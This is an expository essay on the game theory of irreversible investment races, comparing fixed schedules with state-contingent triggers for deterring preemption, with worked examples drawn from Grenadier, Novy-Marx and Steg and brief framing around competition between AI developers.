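# Whether state-contingent strategies can deter preemption in investment races with partly observed capabilities

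## Irreversible investment races, preemption and the two kinds of strategy

In an investment race, rivals build up capital or technology over time, and each side's return depends on how much the other has built. In the textbook case, two firms add capacity in the same market. A player's stock is what it has accumulated so far. The investment is irreversible, meaning that a player cannot recover the money it has spent on, for example, a plant or a research programme.

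Waiting lets a player in such a race learn more before it spends, but hurrying may discourage its rival from investing. Economists call it preemption when a player invests earlier, or more, than it otherwise would in order to make investment less worthwhile for its rival. When both players preempt, both can end up worse off than if they had waited. The question is whether a player can remove its rival's temptation to preempt with a rule that reacts to both sides' current stocks, where a schedule fixed in advance cannot, and whether such a rule still works when each side sees the other's stock late, with error or not at all.

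People now ask this question about AI developers and about states, because much of their AI spending is sunk and rivals may not see their strongest systems. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when profit-maximising AI firms would slow down without government intervention. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

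### Sunk capital as a risk and as a commitment

A firm that can build a plant this year or next may gain by waiting, because if demand turns out to be weak, it can still decide not to build. This gain is the option value of waiting. Real options analysis, a branch of finance, treats investment opportunities like financial options, which give their holders the right but not the obligation to buy something. The standard version calculates the best time to invest as if the firm had no competitors. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, objected that firms in many markets cannot choose their timing independently, and that competition dramatically changes the answer.

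Sinking money into a plant is risky for its owner, but it also signals to rivals that the plant will keep running. The owner can't recover the cost by shutting down, so rivals must expect the plant's output to stay on the market and hold prices down. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) describes investment in real assets as a credible commitment for this reason, and adds that long commitments are risky because future returns are uncertain. Models that Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit published in the late 1970s and 1980 introduced the idea that a leading firm might build extra capacity to discourage a follower.

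Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published the classic model of preemption in 1985, in which two firms decide when to adopt a new technology. As *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2016) describes it, the firm that adopts first can deter the other for a while, because competition would cut the second adopter's benefits below the immediate cost of adoption. Each firm therefore tries to adopt just before the other to gain the temporary monopoly, even though the cost of adoption falls over time, which gives both a good reason to delay. In an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, firms did not try to preempt each other because they committed to adoption dates at the outset and could not respond to each other's moves.

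The word "preemption" also has a military sense. Preemption by investment reduces a rival's incentive to build the next plant or model but leaves its existing stock intact, whereas a preventive attack destroys what the rival has already built. Fudenberg and Koh mention two AI proposals that would sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres. Such a threat changes the structure of the race, because a rival could then destroy a stock that its owner cannot reduce.

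### Schedules and reactions

A fixed schedule, or open-loop strategy, is a plan that a player sets at the start and that never responds to what the rival does. It may respond to outside events. "Add a plant whenever demand reaches a new high" is still a fixed schedule, because demand is nature's move. A state-contingent strategy, or closed-loop strategy, makes investment depend on the current state of the race, including both players' stocks. (Usage varies. Genc and Zaccour (2013), in *Capacity Investments in a Stochastic Dynamic Game*, keep "closed-loop" for players who remember the whole past, and say "Markov" for those who look only at the present state.)

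A small example shows why the difference matters. Firms A and B can each build up to two plants, in period 1 or period 2, at a cost of 10 per plant. Sales come after period 2. Between the two periods, both firms learn whether demand is strong or weak, which are equally likely. If demand is strong, each plant earns 23 if there is only one, 16 if there are two, 9 if there are three, and less if there are four. If demand is weak, each plant earns 8 however many there are, which is less than its cost.

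Suppose each firm follows a fixed schedule of building nothing in period 1 and one plant in period 2 if demand is strong. Each firm earns 16 − 10 = 6 if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak, so it expects to earn 3. These schedules form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone. If one firm built a second plant, there would be three in total and each plant would lose 1. If it instead built its single plant in period 1, it would earn 6 if demand were strong and lose 2 if it were weak, for an average of 2. This is 1 less than it expects to earn by waiting, and that difference is the option value of waiting.

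Now suppose A departs from the plan and builds two plants in period 1, and demand turns out strong. Under its schedule B must build, but its plant would be the third on the market, earning 9 against a cost of 10. The schedule was B's best plan at the start, but following it now would lose 1, while staying out would lose nothing. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, raises the same difficulty about fixed schedules in a much richer model of capacity investment: the firm has to keep investing after its rival has made that investment unprofitable, and it has no obvious way to commit to doing so.

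If B is free to change its mind, A can count on B doing so. A's two early plants then make a profit of 12 if demand is strong and a loss of 4 if it is weak. The average profit is 4, which is more than the 3 A would make by waiting.

| What happens | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait, and each builds one plant if demand is strong | 3 | 3 |
| A builds one plant early, B builds one if demand is strong | 2 | 3 |
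| A builds two plants early, B keeps to its schedule | −3 | −0.5 |
| A builds two plants early, B stays out | 4 | 0 |

A captures the opportunity worth 3 that B would have had, but gives up an option value of 1 on each of two plants. The second plant serves only to keep B out, since A would earn 13 from one plant and only 12 from two if it had the market to itself and demand were strong. B has the same incentive, and if both firms act on it, there are four plants and each firm expects to lose more than 3.

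Fixed schedules and Markov rules, which respond to the current state, sometimes lead to the same investment. Genc and Zaccour study a two-period duopoly in which new capacity comes into use one period after the firm pays for it. When the two firms start with equal capacity, both kinds of strategy produce the same investment. In a case where one firm starts small and the other already has more capacity than it needs, the small firm invests more, and earns more, under Markov rules. *Market-Entry Sequencing under Uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Huchzermeier and Trigeorgis, 2010) cites a result by Fudenberg and David Levine that the two kinds of equilibrium converge as the number of players grows. A fixed schedule is therefore a fair description of a firm too small for rivals to respond to, but this reasoning does not apply to two large rivals.

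### Which threats count

B's fixed schedule did protect B as long as A believed that B would build whatever happened. A expected to lose 3 by building early, so it did not. The schedule worked as a threat, but B would not want to carry it out. Game theorists rule out such threats by requiring subgame perfection. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole 2001) defines this as the requirement that the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories that the players never expected to reach. The two schedules fail this requirement once B can see A's plants and respond, because building anyway is no longer B's best reply after A has built two.

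A Markov perfect equilibrium also requires that the players' rules depend only on the current state and be best replies to each other from every state, however the players reached it. Maskin and Tirole define the state as the part of the past that still affects the players' options and payoffs. In the example, the state after period 1 consists of the plants already standing and the level of demand. One such rule is "Build one plant if demand is strong and the rival has fewer than two."

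A history-dependent strategy can also take account of how the current state came about. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, both firms keep to a slow pace as long as neither has deviated, and after any deviation both race at full speed forever. With the same current capabilities, the firms will therefore behave differently depending on whether either has ever deviated. A state-contingent strategy in the strict sense cannot do this, because the state is the same in both cases.

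Maskin and Tirole give two reasons for giving up the extra room for punishment. The practical one is that fewer equilibria make for sharper predictions. The other is the principle that bygones are bygones, so situations alike in everything that matters should be played alike. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein objected to strategies of this sort with the example of a bargainer whose rule is to demand half the surplus, but who has demanded 60 per cent seventeen times running. If the rule ignores the past, the other side must still expect a demand for half, which is a strange thing to believe by then. Maskin and Tirole answer that this story is really about players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that in such a game each side's beliefs should change with what the other does. This is a good answer, but it complicates the state when stocks are hidden, because the state must then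 include what each side believes about the other.

The example also understates what reactions can do, because it stops after period 2. B's only sensible response to early building is to give way, which is what makes early building worthwhile. In a longer race, B could respond by investing more later, and Steg's 2024 model relies on such reactions. Novy-Marx likewise argues that a leader can shut out a follower only in static markets, with no demand growth, demand uncertainty or depreciation. When there are always future opportunities to compete for, the smaller firm also has reason to invest, to stop the larger one from taking them.

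### Four ways of not seeing the rival

So far we have assumed that B knows exactly what A has built, in time to act on it. A player may instead observe a rival's stock late, with random error, only when the rival deploys it, or never.

The observation lag is the delay between an action and the moment it becomes visible. In the two-period example, a short lag does no harm if B learns of A's plants before making its own decision in period 2. With a longer lag, B must decide without knowing about them. In a race without a fixed end, the effect of the lag is a matter of degree, because a player acts on old information for as long as the lag lasts. The lag may also be unpredictable. In *Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), a firm learns that its rival has stopped developing only after a random delay.

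A report can also be prompt but wrong. Suppose B receives a report on A's plants that confuses "none" with "two" one time in ten, and that B takes it at face value. Building two plants early now earns A an average of 3.3, because one time in ten B fails to notice and builds as well. Waiting earns A 3.35, because one time in ten B stays out for no reason and leaves A the whole market. A therefore does slightly better by waiting, though the errors leave B worse off. If the error rate falls to one in twenty, preempting is again the better choice for A. These results would change if B discounted the report to allow for errors. Strategies that require an instant response to every move are especially vulnerable to such errors. Novy-Marx describes one that would let two firms share a monopoly's profits, but warns that it depends critically on perfect information.

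In the third case, the owner has the stock and can build on it before any outsider knows it exists. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats AI models this way. A firm's internal capability becomes visible to its rival, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only when the firm deploys it. Fudenberg and Koh hold the lag before deployment fixed. An owner who can choose when to deploy must also decide how long to keep the capability hidden.

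If B never sees A's plants, the plants cannot deter B from building. B will build when demand is strong, A's two early plants will lose money, and the schedules in which both firms wait are again an equilibrium, this time without relying on an empty threat. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues make the general point that equilibria in fixed schedules are the right ones to study when information lags are infinite or when firms have bound themselves in advance. This is somewhat reassuring in a game where the only reason to build early is to be seen doing it, but much less so in a race where a secret lead is valuable in itself, because a player who cannot see the rival's stock cannot respond to it and has to act on a guess.

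## Fixed schedules and simple price triggers

The two-plant example ended after one round of building. In the model most of this literature uses, two firms keep adding capacity to the same market indefinitely, at any moment and in amounts as small as they like. Grenadier solved this model for fixed schedules, and later authors studied what happens when the firms can react.

### The common model

Each unit of capacity costs 1, lasts for ever and has no resale value. It produces one unit of output a year at no running cost, and both firms always produce at full capacity. If K is the two firms' total capacity, the price of their output is

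P = X × K^(−1/γ)

γ is the price elasticity of demand, so when the price falls by 1 per cent, buyers want about γ per cent more. Steg assumes that γ is greater than 1, so extra output brings in extra revenue, even for a monopolist. The level of demand, X, follows a geometric Brownian motion, a random path whose percentage changes do not depend on its past. Its average growth rate is μ a year and its volatility is σ. The firms discount future profits at r a year.

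The running example sets r = 0.06, μ = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and γ = 1.5. If the firms have 8 units between them, K^(1/γ) is 4 and the price is X/4. A unit costs 1, so at a price of 0.10 it earns back 10 per cent of its cost each year.

The solution also needs a number β, which is the positive root of

μβ + ½σ²β(β − 1) = r

The example sets β, which measures how much a firm loses by waiting for demand to grow, to 2. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) gives the rule that a payment of 1 received when demand first climbs from X to a higher level Y is worth (X/Y)^β today. With β = 2, a payment received when demand first doubles is worth a quarter of its face value. More volatile demand lowers β because high levels of demand then tend to arrive sooner.

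The firms' values are finite only if β is greater than γ. If the firms build just enough to stop the price from rising above a fixed level, their total capacity grows in line with X^γ, which averages 3 per cent a year in the example. If capacity grew as fast as the discount rate of 6 per cent, the present value of all their future building costs would be infinite.

### Three benchmark triggers

Suppose first that the industry consists of a great many tiny firms, and that some of them build whenever the price reaches a level p. Their new capacity stops the price from going any higher. If the price could rise freely, a unit built at p would earn revenue worth p/(r − μ), or 20p in the example. The cap removes a fraction 1/β of this value, which here is half. Firms keep entering until a new unit is worth exactly what it costs, so p/(r − μ) × (1 − 1/β) must equal 1. Solving for p gives the zero-profit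 trigger:

p* = (r − μ) × β/(β − 1) = 0.05 × 2 = 0.10

Building loses money when the price is below the trigger p*. At a price of 0.05, a new unit is worth only 0.75, though a firm that ignored future competitors would value it at 1. The trigger rises with uncertainty. If σ were 0.3 instead of 0.2, p* would be about 0.13.

The price p* can also be derived from the case of an investor with exclusive rights to a project, who should wait until it is worth β/(β − 1) times its cost, or twice its cost in the example. A unit that would never face new competition is worth exactly 2 at a price of 0.10. An investor who wrongly believed that nobody else would ever build would therefore invest at the same moment as one who correctly foresaw all later building. Steg's *Irreversible Investment in Oligopoly* (2009) proves this for a competitive market, and Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues explain it in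 a model where each firm enters once. If rivals' plans are fixed, their later entry costs the firm the same amount whenever it invests, so the firm can ignore that cost when choosing its date.

A monopolist waits longer, because each new unit lowers the price of everything it already sells. Its extra revenue from one more unit is P × (1 − 1/γ), a third of the price in the example. It builds when this extra revenue, instead of the price itself, reaches 0.10, and its trigger is therefore

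p*/(1 − 1/γ) = 0.30

With two equal firms, each owns half of the existing capacity and bears only half of the loss from a lower price. The other half falls on its rival. The extra revenue from one more unit is then P × (1 − 1/(2γ)), or two thirds of the price, and the trigger under fixed schedules is

p*/(1 − 1/(2γ)) = 0.15

Economists call this Cournot competition, after the nineteenth-century economist who studied firms that choose their own output while taking their rivals' output as given.

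| Who builds | Trigger price | Demand X at which 8 units stop being enough | Total capacity once X reaches 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tiny firms | 0.10 | 0.4 | 41.6 |
| Two equal firms on fixed schedules | 0.15 | 0.6 | 22.6 |
| A monopolist | 0.30 | 1.2 | 8.0 |

For n equal firms, the formula in Steg's 2009 paper gives a trigger of p*/(1 − 1/(nγ)). With ten firms the trigger is 0.107, which fits Grenadier's conclusion that competition pushes investment very close to the point of zero profit. The fit is worse with two firms, because their trigger is still 50% above p*.

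If the firms differ in size, each firm's trigger depends on its share s of total capacity. Novy-Marx's trigger, in the present notation, is p*/(1 − s/γ). A firm with a third of the capacity would build at a price of about 0.13, and one with two thirds would wait until the price reached 0.18. Under fixed schedules, the smaller firm therefore catches up before the larger one builds anything.

### Grenadier's equilibrium and the early builder

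In Grenadier's equilibrium, both firms follow fixed schedules that respond to demand. Suppose each firm has 4 units and demand stands at X = 0.6, so that the price is 0.15. If demand rises by a tenth, to 0.66, the firms need 9.23 units in total to keep the price at 0.15, so each adds about 0.61. If demand then falls, both stop building until it rises above 0.66.

When a firm builds a unit, the unit's revenue is worth 1.5 and its cost is 1. Neither firm wants to build more, because another unit would also reduce the value of the firm's existing units by 0.5. For this reason alone, the option value of waiting is smaller than a monopolist's. In a 2010 talk on *Irreversible Investment in Oligopoly*, Steg attributed the smaller value to the Cournot effect, not to explicit preemption.

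Two rules describe what each firm is doing, and nobody could tell them apart as long as both firms do as expected. "Build 0.61 units by the time demand reaches 0.66" is a fixed schedule because it depends only on demand. "Build whenever the price reaches 0.15" is a state-contingent strategy because the price also depends on the rival's stock.

Now suppose that firm A builds all 1.23 units itself, just before firm B would have built its share. If B follows the schedule, it still adds its 0.61 units when demand reaches 0.66. The market then has about 9.84 units and the price is only 0.144, so A gains nothing by building more. If B follows the price rule, it sees that the price has not gone above 0.15 and does not build. Total capacity is what it would have been anyway, but A now owns the units that B was going to build. Each is worth 1.5 and cost 1, so A gains about 0.3.

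Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, found that Grenadier's triggers form an equilibrium as fixed schedules but not as rules for firms that can react to each other. When firms can react, any firm can invest a little sooner and take its rivals' growth options, meaning their opportunities to expand profitably later.

The schedules remain a Nash equilibrium even if the firms are free to react. Amir explains in *Stochastic Games in Economics and Related Fields* that, in games without chance events, a firm gains nothing from a more sophisticated strategy when its rivals' plans will never change. The same reasoning works when plans respond to demand. But as in the two-plant example, B would want to change its plan once A had built early. By the formula for unequal firms, B would then do best to add about 0.5 units instead of 0.61,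 even if it expected no further surprises.

*Preemptive Capacity Investment under Uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant and Trigeorgis, 2011) traces the problem to Grenadier's model, which assumes, without deriving it, that each firm expects its rival's stock always to match its own. A trigger that appears to depend on both stocks then depends on only one, and the rival cannot depart from the assumed path.

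### One constant trigger for both firms

Only one constant trigger can replace 0.15 once firms can react. Theorem 2 of Steg's 2024 paper shows that if both firms build whenever the price reaches the same constant level, their rules form a Markov perfect equilibrium only when that level is p*. Every investment then has a net present value of zero. Back and Paulsen had already found that firms could end up at the perfectly competitive outcome by playing best replies to each other.

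Steg had to define a strategy in this model before he could prove the theorem. Firms build in tiny amounts at the moments when demand sets a record, so a strategy cannot be defined as a rate of investment. Steg defines it instead as a minimum stock, and the firm builds just enough to stay at or above that minimum. With a trigger of 0.15, the minimum is (X/0.15)^1.5 minus the rival's stock, so it falls by one unit for every unit the rival adds. At X = 0.66, for example, the minimum is 5.23 units if the rival has 4, and 4.23 if the rival has 5.

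Rules like these do not determine which firm builds. If both firms have 4 units when demand reaches 0.66, both rules would be satisfied if either firm added 1.23 units or if they shared the addition. Steg therefore also requires that, in an equilibrium, there is an outcome from every state that satisfies both rules and that neither firm would exchange for any other outcome its rival's rule allows.

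If the trigger is 0.10, B will build whenever the price reaches that level, so A knows that the price will never go higher and that a new unit can never be worth more than its cost. Each unit A builds would just break even, so A is equally willing to do all the building or leave it all to B. B is in the same position. Each firm's profit is the same however they divide the new capacity, so neither has a reason to change its rule.

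At a higher trigger, each firm wants all the new units. With a trigger of 0.15, the 1.23 units needed when demand reaches 0.66 bring a total profit of about 0.6. Either firm can earn all of it by building just before the other, which will then hold off under its own rule. In equilibrium each firm would therefore have to earn at least 0.6, but that is all there is to share, so however they divide the units, at least one firm would rather take more. The same argument applies to any trigger above 0.10, including the monopoly trigger of 0.30, where each unit taken from the rival brings a profit of 2.

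At a lower trigger, neither firm wants to build. With a trigger of 0.08, the price never rises above 0.08, so a new unit is worth at most 0.8 and loses at least 0.2. Each firm would prefer that the other build. But the two rules together require one of them to build when the price reaches 0.08, and that firm would do better with a different rule.

In general, a new unit that only replaces one of the rival's is worth p/p* when the price is at the trigger. The owner need not count the lower price of its existing output as a loss from building the unit, because the price would have fallen anyway. The trigger of 0.15, at which a unit that adds to total capacity just breaks even, therefore does not hold up against a rival that makes room for the new unit.

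### The preemption trap

Steg calls this outcome a preemption trap. Both firms would earn more if they could keep the trigger at 0.15, but any constant trigger that makes new capacity profitable also gives each firm a reason to invest first. The firms keep the value of their existing capacity but lose the option value of waiting. Their customers are better off because the price never rises above 0.10.

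The trap depends on the trigger being constant. When A takes a unit from B, both firms keep building at the same price as before, so taking the unit doesn't reduce A's chances of future profit. Theorem 2 covers only the simplest rules, and Steg shows in the same paper that firms can keep some of the option value if the trigger depends on each firm's stock and so falls when the larger firm grows.

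Even for those rules, the equilibrium at p* is a rather odd prediction. The argument for it is that firms build early to take each other's profits, but at p* no profits are left to take, and firms build because they are indifferent. Steg finds this much less reasonable than the behaviour in his other equilibria.

The complete loss of profit also depends on firms being able to add capacity continuously in small amounts. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues cite the economist Robert Pindyck for the point that this is an extreme assumption, and that most business decisions involve large, separate investments. When each of two firms has one large project, the firm that goes first must still invest earlier than a monopolist would, to avoid being second. But according to Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, both firms keep a positive option value. The second firm can wait for the right moment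 to enter, and neither firm will hurry to be first if being second is worth more.

Property development offers some evidence that competition makes firms wait less. *Irreversible investment, real options and competition* examined 1,214 condominium developments in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. When the volatility of returns rose by one standard deviation, developers were 13 per cent less likely to go ahead, about the same effect as a 9 per cent fall in real prices. Where there were more potential competitors near a site, the risk specific to that project no longer caused developers to delay. This is consistent with preemption, but the Cournot effect would also shorten waiting when there are more firms, even if none of them reacts to another. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether developers held back after a neighbour had built early.

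### Where fixed schedules still make sense

Fixed schedules became popular in early work on dynamic games largely because they are much easier to analyse. Amir reports a broad consensus that committing indefinitely to a complete course of action is unrealistic in most cases of interest. The main exceptions are cases where firms cannot see their rivals' moves or cannot change their own plans.

In Amir's example of unseen moves, firms invest in research and then choose how much to produce before they can observe each other's new technology. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues add that a firm may find it easier to learn about a market's prospects than about its rivals' likely moves. A schedule that responds to demand alone uses only the information such a firm has.

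In the common model, however, a firm that knows the level of demand can work out total capacity from the price, even if its rival hides its plants. If X is 0.6 and the price is 0.15, the market must contain 8 units, so a firm that owns 4 knows that its rival has the other 4. A rival's stock stays hidden only if its output has no visible effect on the price, or if firms cannot tell whether a low price comes from weak demand or from extra capacity. A stock not yet in use meets the first condition.

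The argument from commitment holds only for as long as firms are committed. *Oligopoly Extraction of a Nonrenewable Common Property Resource* (Reinganum and Stokey, 1981) treats the length of the commitment period as an important part of any such game. A firm that has signed contracts for five years of construction may be unable to respond to its rival during those years, but it can respond when it plans the next five. The contracts must also be costly to cancel, because A would still gain by building first if B could easily stop building, even if B could not speed up.

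## How reactions to current stocks can deter preemption

In Theorem 3 of his 2024 paper, Steg avoids the preemption trap by replacing the constant trigger with one that falls as the larger firm grows. A firm that builds early then lowers the price at which both firms will build later, which reduces what its own plants will earn. Steg proves that such rules can be best replies to each other from every state and still leave both firms a profit.

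### Defining a reaction in continuous time

When Back and Paulsen showed that firms could preempt Grenadier's triggers, they admitted that they did not know how to define the game for firms that react to each other. Paulsen explains why this is hard in *Essays in Equilibrium Finance* (2012), whose first chapter is their article. A strategy cannot prescribe a rate of building, and if it prescribes the stock itself, two sensible-looking rules may not determine what happens. Suppose each firm's rule is to hold whatever stock its rival held a moment ago. If the firms start with equal stocks, they follow these rules as long as their stocks stay equal, whether they never build, build a little or build without limit.

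Steg's minimum stock avoids the need for a rate. For firm A it is a function φ of demand and of B's stock, and it determines what A owns:

A's stock = the larger of its initial stock and the highest value φ has reached so far

If demand drops or B builds, φ falls, but A keeps its existing stock because investment is irreversible. The theory of fixed schedules has the same form. In the 2010 talk, Steg showed that under such schedules each firm keeps its stock above a moving level that is the same for all firms and depends only on outside events. The new element in 2024 is that the level also depends on the rival's stock.

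Steg requires that neither firm prefer another outcome that its rival's rule allows. This is demanding because a firm may consider outcomes in which it jumps ahead, waits forever or follows no rule at all. But he does not require the rules to determine a unique outcome, since that would exclude even simple price triggers.

This definition doesn't determine which firm builds when the price is at the trigger and either could, so Steg and Novy-Marx each choose the order themselves. In the proof of Theorem 3, Steg picks the outcome in which the smaller firm builds first. Novy-Marx had earlier treated continuous time as the limit of ever shorter periods, in which both firms build very fast but the smaller one infinitely faster.

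### A trigger that depends on the larger stock

In Theorem 3, both firms build whenever the price reaches

p* + c/max(q1, q2)

Here q1 and q2 are the two firms' stocks, and c is a constant that both firms use. If c is zero, the trigger is p* and investment earns no profit. A higher c makes both firms wait for a higher price. The theorem holds if each firm's initial stock is at least c(2γ − 1)/p*.

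In the running example, p* is 0.10 and γ is 1.5, so each initial stock must be at least 20 times c. If both firms start with 1 unit, c can be at most 0.05. The table shows how the firms' stocks grow when c is 0.05, and compares them with their stocks at the same level of demand under the fixed-schedule trigger of 0.15 and under the zero-profit trigger.

| Each firm's stock | Trigger price | Demand X at that point | Stock under fixed schedules | Stock at zero profit |
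|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.238 | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.315 | 1.52 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.511 | 3.14 | 5.77 |

The limit on c prevents building from triggering more building. Suppose the firms used c = 0.05 with only half a unit each. The trigger would be 0.20. If A added 0.1 units when the price reached it, the price would fall to 0.188, but the trigger would fall further, to 0.183. Because the price would still be above the trigger, the firms would build more under the rules, lowering the trigger again. With 1 unit each, the same addition lowers the price to 0.1452 and the trigger to 0.1455, so the price is just below the trigger and building stops.

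With the highest permitted c, the starting trigger is p* + p*/(2γ − 1), which equals p*/(1 − 1/(2γ)), the trigger for two equal firms on fixed schedules. The triggers match because when A adds a very small amount at this point, the price and the trigger fall together, so the level of demand at which B will next build does not change. The same is true under fixed schedules, so A has the same reason to wait for a price of 0.15.

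The match holds only at the start. The trigger is 50 per cent above p* when each firm has 1 unit, 25 per cent above at 2 units and 10 per cent above at 5. By the time demand has slightly more than doubled, the firms' stocks are much closer to the zero-profit level than to the fixed-schedule level.

### What happens when one firm jumps ahead

Suppose firms A and B each have 1 unit, demand has reached 0.238 and the price is 0.15. A suddenly builds half a unit instead of growing in step with B. The market now has 2.5 units, and the price drops to 0.129. The trigger also falls, to about 0.133, because the larger stock is now 1.5 units.

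B waits to build until demand has risen by about 3 per cent, which brings the price back up to 0.133. With a constant trigger of 0.15, it would have waited until demand had risen by 16 per cent.

B then builds alone. Its new units do not lower the trigger while A's stock is larger, so the trigger stays at 0.133 until B also has 1.5 units. B gets there when demand reaches 0.277, the level at which both firms would have had 1.5 units if A had never jumped. From then on the two firms grow together on the path they would have followed anyway. A's lead is temporary, whereas against a constant trigger the extra units would have permanently added to its share.

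During the catch-up, A sells more than it otherwise would, which almost makes up for the lower price and for having paid for its half unit early. By Steg's value function, A's value falls from 1.5 before the jump to 1.498 afterwards, net of the cost of building, and B's falls from 1.5 to 1.471.

A therefore gains nothing by jumping, but it loses only 0.002 and can cost B almost 0.03. That loss is enough to deter a firm that cares only about its own profit. A firm with another reason to be ahead, such as a prize for size or a wish to weaken its rival, might well jump.

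B's response is credible because building is profitable for B. In the example where the firms punish a deviation by racing for ever, the punishment hurts them both. Here, B stops gaining on A once their stocks are equal, and neither firm needs to remember how the stocks became unequal.

Steg describes the deterrent as extra investment by one firm inducing the other to invest more. This is true relative to a constant trigger, but it could mislead. He proves in an appendix that the level of demand at which the firms next build rises with either firm's stock, even though the price trigger falls as the larger firm grows. Without the jump, B would have added about 0.09 units by the time demand had risen by 3 per cent. After the jump, B adds nothing until demand has risen by that much. B still holds back in response to A's larger stock, but by less than under a constant trigger and only temporarily.

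This answers a question that Back and Paulsen left open. They considered rules under which firms build at a level of demand that rises with both stocks, and asked whether p* was the only trigger of this kind that could withstand preemption. They expected other equilibria to need punishments, and thought firms following these rules could not punish a rival, since they would invest less when the rival had invested more. Steg's trigger is another of this kind that withstands preemption. With it, B can deter A without ever building sooner than it otherwise would have.

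### Why the larger firm is indifferent and the smaller one is not

The formula for the trigger looks arbitrary until one multiplies it by the larger firm's stock, q. This gives the firm's yearly revenue when the price is at the trigger:

q × (p* + c/q) = p*q + c

In the example, A's revenue is 0.15 when it has 1 unit, 0.20 when it has 1.5 and 0.25 when it has 2. Each further unit therefore adds 0.10, which is what a unit earns at the zero-profit trigger and just covers its cost. If the trigger stayed at 0.15, each unit that A took from B would add 0.15 and be worth 1.5.

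The same pattern holds for the value of the whole firm. In Steg's value function, the larger firm, A, is worth q + c/p* at the trigger, which in the example is the cost of its stock plus 0.5. Another unit costs 1 and raises this value by 1. If B builds the unit instead, A's value does not change, because q is A's own stock. A is therefore equally willing to build the next unit or leave it to B. Steg derived the trigger by requiring this indifference, reasoning that the firm best placed to accumulate too much should gain nothing from adding more.

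The smaller firm gains from building while it is behind, because its new units earn a profit without lowering the trigger price for later investment. It would be worse off if the larger firm built those units instead. Steg notes that if firms had to be indifferent between being ahead and being behind, the only possible trigger would be the constant p*. The smaller firm's profit from catching up is therefore tied to the profit that both firms keep.

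Once the stocks are equal, a firm that adds a unit becomes the larger one and lowers the trigger. Neither firm can gain by investing first, and in the outcome Steg selects, they grow in equal steps.

Smaller firms catch up even under fixed schedules, so catching up alone does not show that firms are reacting to each other. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to observe what a small firm does after a large one expands unexpectedly. A firm on a fixed schedule would carry on as planned, while a firm using Steg's trigger would pause and then catch up.

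### How far the trigger must fall

A trigger that falls when the larger firm grows does not always deter preemption. Grenadier's triggers have this property if firms use them as rules, because a firm builds at a lower price when its share of total capacity shrinks. Starting from 1 unit each, B's trigger falls at a rate of 0.0375 per unit that A adds, while Steg's trigger with c = 0.05 falls at a rate of 0.05.

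The difference determines whether preemption is profitable. Novy-Marx worked out how fast the trigger must fall to leave the larger firm indifferent, and his condition gives 0.05 in the example. With Grenadier's triggers, A's early units still displace some of B's, so A profits from building them. Novy-Marx shows that Grenadier's triggers leave preemption profitable whenever the price elasticity of demand is greater than 1, as it is here. When demand is less elastic, the smaller firm responds to a preemptive unit by building more, and the same triggers form an equilibrium.

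### How the proof covers every other deviation

The half-unit jump is only one of the moves A could try. To rule out all of them, Steg uses a verification argument, which means writing down a candidate for a firm's value in every state and checking it against a list of conditions.

Some of the conditions ensure that the candidate value equals what the firm earns in the proposed outcome. While nobody is building, current profit and the expected change in value must together give the required return r. When the firm builds, each unit must raise the firm's value by exactly 1, the price of a unit. When its rival builds in the proposed outcome, the firm's value must stay the same.

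The remaining conditions ensure that A has no better strategy. In every state, one more unit of a firm's own stock must be worth at most its cost of 1, and one more unit of its rival's stock must never make the firm better off. Whatever path A chooses, it therefore cannot profit from the units it buys or from any it induces B to build. The minimum initial stock is needed here too, because with smaller stocks a unit bought shortly before the price reached the trigger could be worth more than its cost, and A would preempt.

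### Too many equilibria

Theorem 3 holds for every permitted value of c, including zero, so the example has a continuum of equilibria. If each firm has 1 unit and the price is 0.15, each firm is worth 1 + 10c, so both prefer the highest permitted value of c, 0.05. But nothing in the theory requires them to choose it, and the zero-profit equilibrium satisfies the same definition.

The firms must also choose the same value of c. Suppose A uses c = 0.05 while B uses 0.02. B's trigger is lower than A's at every size, so only B builds and A stays at 1 unit forever. A would do better to adopt B's value. The rules are best replies only when they match, so each firm must know which equilibrium the other is playing to know how long to wait.

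The range widens if the trigger may take other forms. Novy-Marx had earlier found a family of Markov perfect equilibria in which the trigger depends on the smaller firm's share of capacity rather than the larger firm's absolute stock. The larger firm is again indifferent, and the smaller one again catches up. In the most profitable of these equilibria, the trigger is 0.15 when the firms have equal capacity. If A jumps from 1 unit to 1.5, the trigger falls to about 0.136, then climbs back to 0.15 as B catches up. Novy-Marx calls this a bribe. The smaller firm rewards the larger one for holding back by letting prices rise as its own share grows.

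Under this rule, the equal-stock trigger stays at 0.15 however large the market becomes. The margin in Steg's equilibria therefore shrinks because of his particular formula, not because of a general limit on what reactions to current stocks can achieve.

Novy-Marx also describes a Markov perfect equilibrium in which two equal firms wait for the monopoly trigger of 0.30, because each would instantly match anything the other built early. The table gives each firm's value in the same state, with 1 unit each and a price of 0.15.

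| Equilibrium | Trigger when the firms are equal | Value of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Steg, c = 0 | 0.10 at every size | 1.00 |
| Steg, c = 0.025 | 0.125 at 1 unit, then falling towards 0.10 | 1.25 |
| Steg, c = 0.05 | 0.15 at 1 unit, then falling towards 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Novy-Marx, trigger based on shares | 0.15 at every size | 3.00 |
| Novy-Marx, shared monopoly | 0.30 at every size | 3.75 |

The same two firms, with the same costs and information, can thus earn anything from no profit on new investment to full monopoly profits. In Steg's best equilibrium, they earn a quarter of the profit on new investment that they would earn under fixed schedules.

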